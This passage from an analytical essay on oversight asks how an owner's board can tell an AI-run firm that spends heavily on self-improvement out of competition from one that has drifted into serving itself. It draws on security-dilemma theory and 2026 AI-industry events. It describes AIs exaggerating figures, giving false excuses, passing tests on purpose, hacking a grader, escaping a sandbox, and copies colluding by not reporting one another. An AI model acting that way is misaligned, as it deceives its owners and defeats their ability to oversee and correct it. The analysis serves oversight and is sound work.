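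The number of runs needed would depend on how similar the two kinds of agent are. If 95% of drifted agents and 20% of faithful ones had a high share, eight runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 95% and 90%, as in the earlier race example, it would take about 430 runs of each. Even if each run lasted only one simulated year, those 860 runs would cost about $90,000 at GPT-6 Sol's fees and $700,000 at Astra's, excluding the cost of the rivals.

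An agent following an instruction to favour the firm may behave differently from one that has drifted into doing so by itself. A second version could start with only faithful agents, then retrain some on whatever beats their rivals and others on the same business results without rivals. If payouts fell much further in the group trained against rivals, competition would be changing the agents' goals or habits as well as their circumstances.

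## What could tell a competitive firm from one serving itself

The experiment just described would compare hundreds of simulated firms, but the freight company's board has only one real firm, and it can't rerun the past year without rivals to see what the AI would have done. Governments have long had the same difficulty. When a neighbouring country buys tanks, they can't tell from the tanks whether it is frightened or planning an invasion.

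### Arming from fear and arming for conquest

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In one of his examples, a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. If those countries build more ships in response, Britain feels less safe and builds more too.

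Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look just like offensive ones. If they look different, a frightened state can protect itself with fortresses, which are no use for invading, so buying tanks is evidence that a state plans to attack. But a state's purchases can still mislead. An aggressor also wants fortresses to protect its own territory, and a frightened state may buy tanks if it thinks that whoever strikes first will win.

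Self-investment is more like a navy, which can defend or attack, than a fortress, which can only defend. Better AI helps the freight company keep its customers, but it would also help an AI that had other goals. Trucks are closer to fortresses because they also help keep customers but are of little use to an AI that wants to become more capable. If trucks would have met the competition just as well, the board should ask why the AI didn't buy them.

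Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, treated the problem as a question of probability in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) and *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). When a state sees its neighbour arming, it revises its estimate of how likely the neighbour is to be aggressive, just as the board revises its estimate of how likely drift is.

In Kydd's model of reassurance, two sides interact twice, with lower stakes in the first round. A side that cooperates in the first round risks being exploited. If that risk is tiny, even an aggressive side will cooperate, so that it can exploit a trusting opponent in the second round. If the risk is enormous, neither side will cooperate. There may be a level of risk in between that only a trustworthy side will accept.

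Suppose a state can persuade its neighbour to stop arming by scrapping some of its own tank divisions, and that the neighbour's trust is worth 10 to the state whatever its intentions. For each division it scraps, a frightened state loses 1 in safety, while an aggressive state loses 3 because it also gives up land it hoped to take.

| Divisions scrapped | Cost to a frightened state | Cost to an aggressive state | Who would do it for a gain of 10 |
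|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Only the frightened state |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | Neither |

Any number of divisions from four to nine would separate the two states. But the aggressive state may gain more from being trusted, since it could attack a neighbour that had stopped preparing. If trust is worth 23 to it, only eight or nine divisions will work. If trust is worth 30, no number will, because the aggressive state would still gain by matching the largest gesture the frightened state is willing to make. A gesture therefore separates the two only if the aggressive state would lose more by making it than it would gain from being trusted, while the frightened state would still come out ahead.

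Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced at the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Withdrawing the tanks was stronger evidence of peaceful intent than a speech about peace, because a leader who planned to invade Western Europe could easily have given the speech but would have needed the tanks.

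Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) describes three ways for a state to show that it only wants security: agree to arms control, switch to defensive weapons, or hold back on its own. Glaser also stressed that any restraint may be too risky for a state in serious danger, so its failure to hold back is poor evidence of greed. Similarly, a carrier's high spending on self-improvement is better evidence that it is serving itself if it has a comfortable lead than if cutting back would lose it its customers within a month.

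A board has an advantage over a government because it can read the firm's books and demand explanations. Competition gives the AI no reason to hide anything from the firm's owners.

### Spending more than the benchmark

A drifted firm that wants to grow should spend more than the benchmark share. The better the board knows the benchmark, the more it can infer from the excess. Suppose its best estimate of the benchmark is 70%, and that spending shares follow a bell curve centered on 70% for faithful firms and 80% for drifted ones. If both curves have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a drifted firm is about 7.4 times as likely as a faithful one to spend 80%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, because the board is less sure what a faithful firm would choose, the ratio drops to about 1.6.

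Nobody yet knows the benchmark for an AI-run firm to within 5 points, or even 10. Even with the right benchmark, the test can mislead in both directions. A faithful AI that overestimates the returns on better AI will overspend, and a drifted AI that aims only for good quarterly reviews may not exceed the benchmark.

The board also has to be careful about where its figures come from. A drifted AI has a reason to exaggerate rivals' spending, because reporting that they spend 85% would raise the benchmark. Published accounts would help. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures such as how it allocates its compute. If every freight company did this, a board could estimate the benchmark without relying on its own AI.

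### When a rival falls behind

Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that a state reveals a lot about its motives by how it treats weak neighbours, since it has no reason to fear them. The freight board can test its firm's motives in a similar way if its most dangerous rival goes bankrupt or loses a year to a failed project. If rivalry was the real reason for spending 80% on self-improvement, that share should then fall. A firm that has drifted into serving itself will keep spending as before, and its AI will probably name another rival to justify it.

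When a competitor fails, the share of revenue a firm spends on AI may fall less than its board expects. In the earlier Tullock contest, if one of five equal firms fails, each survivor's AI spending falls only from 80% of revenue to 75%, even though it rises in dollars. The money left for the survivor's owners rises by more than half, so payout is the better measure to watch.

Long contracts for compute can delay even that, and the AI may be right that another rival has taken the failed one's place. AI companies usually have a rival close behind them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

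According to the same passage, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. One commenter, RogerDearnaley, guessed that Chinese developers had begun to fall behind, which made American companies less worried about slowing down. A firm driven by rivalry should respond that way. But he also noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much, and Amodei said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained the model. An outsider who sees a firm slow down after a rival's setback can't easily tell which of these reasons mattered.

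### Paying the owners once the lead is safe

A firm that has withheld payouts to survive should start making them once its survival is no longer in doubt. The board should decide in advance what counts as a safe lead, because an AI that is avoiding payouts can keep citing new threats. For example, the board could order a payout of 5% of earnings once independent auditors have found the firm to be a year ahead of its nearest rival at two reviews in a row.

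By the earlier savings arithmetic, a payout of that size slows a firm's growth only slightly. The same is true for a drifted firm, which could pay just to keep the board quiet. Scrapping two tank divisions fails as a signal for the same reason. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of having drifted, and that 90% of faithful firms and 70% of drifted ones pay once their lead is safe. A payment then lowers the chance of drift only to 8%. A refusal is three times as likely from a drifted firm and raises the chance to 25%.

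A board that wants a payment to be stronger evidence has to ask for a bigger one, such as half of a year's earnings. A bigger payment risks weakening a faithful firm if its lead turns out to be less safe than the auditors thought. A firm may also have innocent reasons to pay nothing. Its owners may have chosen to wait, or it may be building up enough capital to survive a few bad years. Either explanation should appear in the plan the board approved, and is less credible if the AI first mentions it when the payment falls due.

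### Candour when the board asks

The board can ask the AI why it spends so much, what the owners could have received instead, and what would make it stop. A faithful AI should answer fully, including the facts that make its own decisions look bad, while a drifted AI has reasons to be vague or to lie. But either could easily say "we are doing this for you", so fluent reassurance is very weak evidence that the AI is faithful.

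The board learns more from the AI's answers when it can check them, so it can include questions whose answers it already knows or ask for predictions. Suppose the AI says in January that it would cut the share to 60% if a particular rival lost its largest customer. If the rival loses that customer in June and the share stays at 80%, the AI either made a bad forecast or gave a false excuse. One such miss is weak evidence because forecasts often fail, but bad luck is a much less likely explanation for five misses that all favour more self-investment.

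An AI-run firm has a better excuse for withholding results from outsiders than from its own board, because competitors could learn from what it publishes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The freight company's AI could reasonably refuse to publish its route-planning results for the same reason, but it can't use that excuse with its board unless a board member has been leaking to a rival.

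An AI may also give an unreliable account of its decisions without meaning to deceive. It may have forgotten why it made a decision, as the shop manager Luna forgot its own policy. Or it may be sincerely wrong about its motives, in which case it will pass every test of honesty even though the firm has drifted towards serving itself.

### Accepting a limit on every rival

The AI says it spends 80% because its rivals do. The board can ask the AI whether it would support a binding rule that required every firm, including its own, to spend less. The table shows the outcome, in millions of dollars, for one of the five firms in the earlier Tullock contest over a $100 million market.

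| What happens | Its AI spending | Its revenue | Left for its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five firms keep racing | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| It halves its AI spending alone | 8 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| All five halve their AI spending | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| The others halve theirs and it cheats | 16 | 33.3 | 17.3 |

A faithful firm won't slow down alone, because that would hurt its owners, and neither will a drifted firm that wants to grow. The board therefore learns almost nothing from a firm's refusal to slow down alone. For example, if 95% of faithful firms and 98% of drifted ones refuse, a refusal favors drift by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03.

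A joint limit on AI spending triples what the owners of a faithful firm receive, and the firm loses no customers. It can't use its rivals as a reason to keep spending, because they have to slow down as well. A drifted firm that values its own growth still has to cut its AI spending by half. If a firm refuses a limit that inspectors can verify, drift explains the refusal better than competition does.

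Suppose 60% of drifted firms would refuse such a limit and 15% of faithful ones would. These rates are invented, like the earlier ones, and give a likelihood ratio of 4. Of the 1,000 firms in the opening example, 60 drifted ones and 135 faithful ones would refuse. If a firm refuses, the board's estimate of the chance that it has drifted rises from 10% to about 31% (60 in 195). That justifies an investigation, but more than two thirds of the firms that refuse are faithful. If the firm accepts, the estimate falls to about 5%.

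The most defensible reason the 135 faithful firms have for refusing a limit is distrust of verification, since the last row of the table shows that every rival has a motive to cheat. If the freight company obeys the limit while the other four secretly keep racing, its owners get $3.1 million, which is $0.9 million less than with no limit. If everyone obeys, they get $8 million more than with no limit. The company should therefore accept unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 90%. But if a cheating rival could ruin the company and cost its owners $60 million, it should refuse when that chance exceeds about 12%. An AI that cites verification as its reason for refusing should be able to tell the board how likely it thinks cheating is and how much the firm would lose.

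A faithful firm might also refuse because the limit leaves out a foreign rival, because it would lock in the current ranking while the firm is behind, or because the agreement would break competition law. The board can then ask the AI what inspection or coverage would change its mind. If the regulator meets those conditions and the AI adds new ones, competition becomes a much less plausible explanation for its refusal.

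A firm's acceptance of a joint limit can also mislead. The market leader may welcome a rule that keeps everyone where they are, whatever its AI values. An AI whose values have drifted, and which plans to make paperclips later, may also prefer a limit because a race would waste steel it could use for them. The test mainly detects an AI that values growth for its own sake, like the locusts in the earlier argument about space.

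The board also can't just multiply the ratios from different tests, because the results may not be independent. Suppose a firm with a safe lead refuses both the limit and the payout. If the two refusals were independent, ratios of 4 and 3 would raise the chance of drift from 10% to 57%. But a faithful AI that is unusually afraid of rivals would also refuse both. If this cut the ratio for refusing the payout from 3 to 1.5, the chance of drift would be 40%.

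### The joint limits that AI companies proposed in 2026

In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about such limits. People still run these companies, so the episode is not a test of whether an AI has drifted, but their motives are hard to read in much the same way as an AI-run firm's.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second was common standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, though he thought parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, though verifying it would be a serious challenge. Anthropic had already suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers worldwide agreed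 and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. Any firm in the freight table that prefers the third row to the first and the first to the second would take this position. A company that wanted to keep racing and expected no agreement would also say this.

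*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House at the end of September. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. A company with almost any motive could sign it, so the signatures don't help distinguish a competitive firm from one serving itself.

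Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Supporting a limit without those details commits a company to little, because nobody can yet work out what the company would have to give up.

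They favour perplexity as a yardstick, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies can go on improving a model in later stages without changing this score. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall. If that carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a company that wanted to keep racing could accept a cap on perplexity and still progress at half speed or more.

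Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve for the same quantity. He also objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants.

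A company that wanted to delay any limit might raise the same objections, but they are good ones, and Ivanov's estimate supports the first. Kaplan also released data that companies rarely share and set out Anthropic's own proposal. A company that wants an effective limit is somewhat more likely to do this than one that wants no limit. If the two companies agreed on a measure and an inspector and one of them then backed out, that would be stronger evidence about its motives.

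Both companies say they have slowed down alone to some extent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman wrote that a pause in September did real harm to the company's competitive position. Besides its six-week delay, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing a Reuters report). The wait Anthropic accepts alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept alongside its rivals, which is the kind of gap the competitive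 explanation predicts.

It is unclear how much of a sacrifice these steps were. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished training one set of models and be moving its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news. The rise may have had other causes, but if the news caused it, the steps made Anthropic's owners richer and were not obviously a sacrifice.

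Karpf (2026) raised a related doubt in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that the company calling for a slowdown was the one winning the race. Support for a limit is weaker evidence of good faith when it comes from the leader than when it comes from a company that is behind. If Anthropic later fell behind and still supported a limit that kept it there, its support would be much stronger evidence.

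### Passing the tests on purpose

Each of these tests is weaker if the AI knows about it, and an AI that has read the literature on signalling will know which answers a faithful firm gives. Suppose half of the drifted firms that would have refused the joint limit realise that refusing would suggest drift, and accept instead. Then only 30% of drifted firms refuse, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and a refusal raises the chance of drift from 10% to just 18%.

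The AI might also tamper with the test. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. If a freight company's AI could alter the auditors' figures, it could pass the test without changing its spending. The board therefore has to keep the compute bills, bank records and auditors' systems out of the AI's reach.

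Whistleblowers can also expose misconduct at human-run companies. Jacob Young, commenting on the six-week delay, expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover for racing ahead. An AI-run firm may have no human employees to notice such misconduct, and copies of one AI may be unwilling to report one another, so outside evaluators would have to detect it.

One partial answer to imitation, suggested by Kydd's model, is to make a drifted firm give up something it wants in order to pass as faithful. An AI can easily say that it supports a limit, but if the limit takes effect, a drifted firm is bound by it. A drifted firm that imitates a faithful one by paying its owners half its earnings has also given up that money. The owners benefit while the imitation lasts, but it may end once the AI no longer needs their trust. A good record is thus a reason to let the AI keep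 running the firm, but a poor reason to give it something the board can't take back, such as control of the voting shares or the power to dismiss the auditors.

### Provoking the rivalry it cites

A drifted firm may also have started the race that it uses as an excuse. A simplified version of the arms-race model of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, shows how much drift this can hide. Suppose two freight companies each invest 15% of their budget in AI for their own reasons, plus three quarters of the share the other invests. If both are faithful, each ends up investing 60% of its budget, because 15 plus three quarters of 60 is 60.

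Now suppose one of the firms drifts and wants to invest 25% for its own reasons instead of 15%. The two firms respond to each other until the drifted firm settles at about 83% and its rival at about 77%. An auditor who takes the rival's 77% as given will calculate that a faithful firm would have invested 15 plus three quarters of 77, or about 73%, so the drifted firm appears to be 10 points over the benchmark. But its share is 23 points higher than it would have been without the drift, and more than half of that rise looks like a response to competition.

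To guard against this, the board can estimate the benchmark from what rivals spent before the firm's surge, and check whether the firm or its rivals raised spending first. Neither method is conclusive, because rivals may have raised their spending in anticipation of the surge or for reasons of their own.

In Jervis's account, frightened states often provoke each other, so provocation does not prove drift either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although Anthropic's stated purpose is to make AI safer for everybody. He thinks the company's good example outweighs this effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic's racing makes others race and that its example pulls them towards better practices, but considers those practices far too weak to justify the racing. They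 disagree about the consequences, and neither argument depends on Anthropic's motives having changed.

Richardson's arithmetic also applies to cuts. If one of the two faithful companies cut its own 15% to 5%, its share would end up at about 37% and its rival's at about 43%, so the rival would slow down too. A faithful AI that complains about the race should therefore be willing to try a small cut and see whether rivals follow. Amodei says something similar happens with safety practices, which other companies adopt after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices. If rivals ignore the cut, the firm can reverse it after a quarter with little harm done. An AI that has blamed its rivals for years without ever proposing such a trial is harder to believe.

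### If the race never eases

The board may never get to run the tests that depend on a rival faltering or a lead becoming safe, but it can look for parts of the business that face less competition. If the freight company holds the only licence in one region and faces four rivals in another, its AI can't blame competition for withholding profits earned in the first. The AI could reply that both regions use the same route-planning system, which has to keep up with the toughest rivals anywhere, so the comparison works better for trucks and payouts than for AI spending.

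The board could also ask the firm to commit now to a later payout. For example, the firm could give an independent trustee the right to pay out half its earnings as soon as auditors declare its lead safe. A drifted firm would lose much of what it wants by agreeing, provided it expects the trustee to be able to collect, while a faithful firm would lose nothing it wants. The firm's response would therefore be close to an ideal signal if the race were likely to end. But if the AI thinks there is only a 2% chance of that, the expected cost to a drifted firm is just 2% of what the trustee could claim, and it will probably sign.

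The remaining option is a payment made during the race itself. A small payment costs either kind of firm little, so it does little to tell them apart. One large enough to deter a drifted firm might also ruin a faithful one if customers leave as soon as its AI falls slightly behind. The board may then have no way to test the firm's behaviour without risking its ruin, and will have to rely on joint limits or on evidence from inside the AI.
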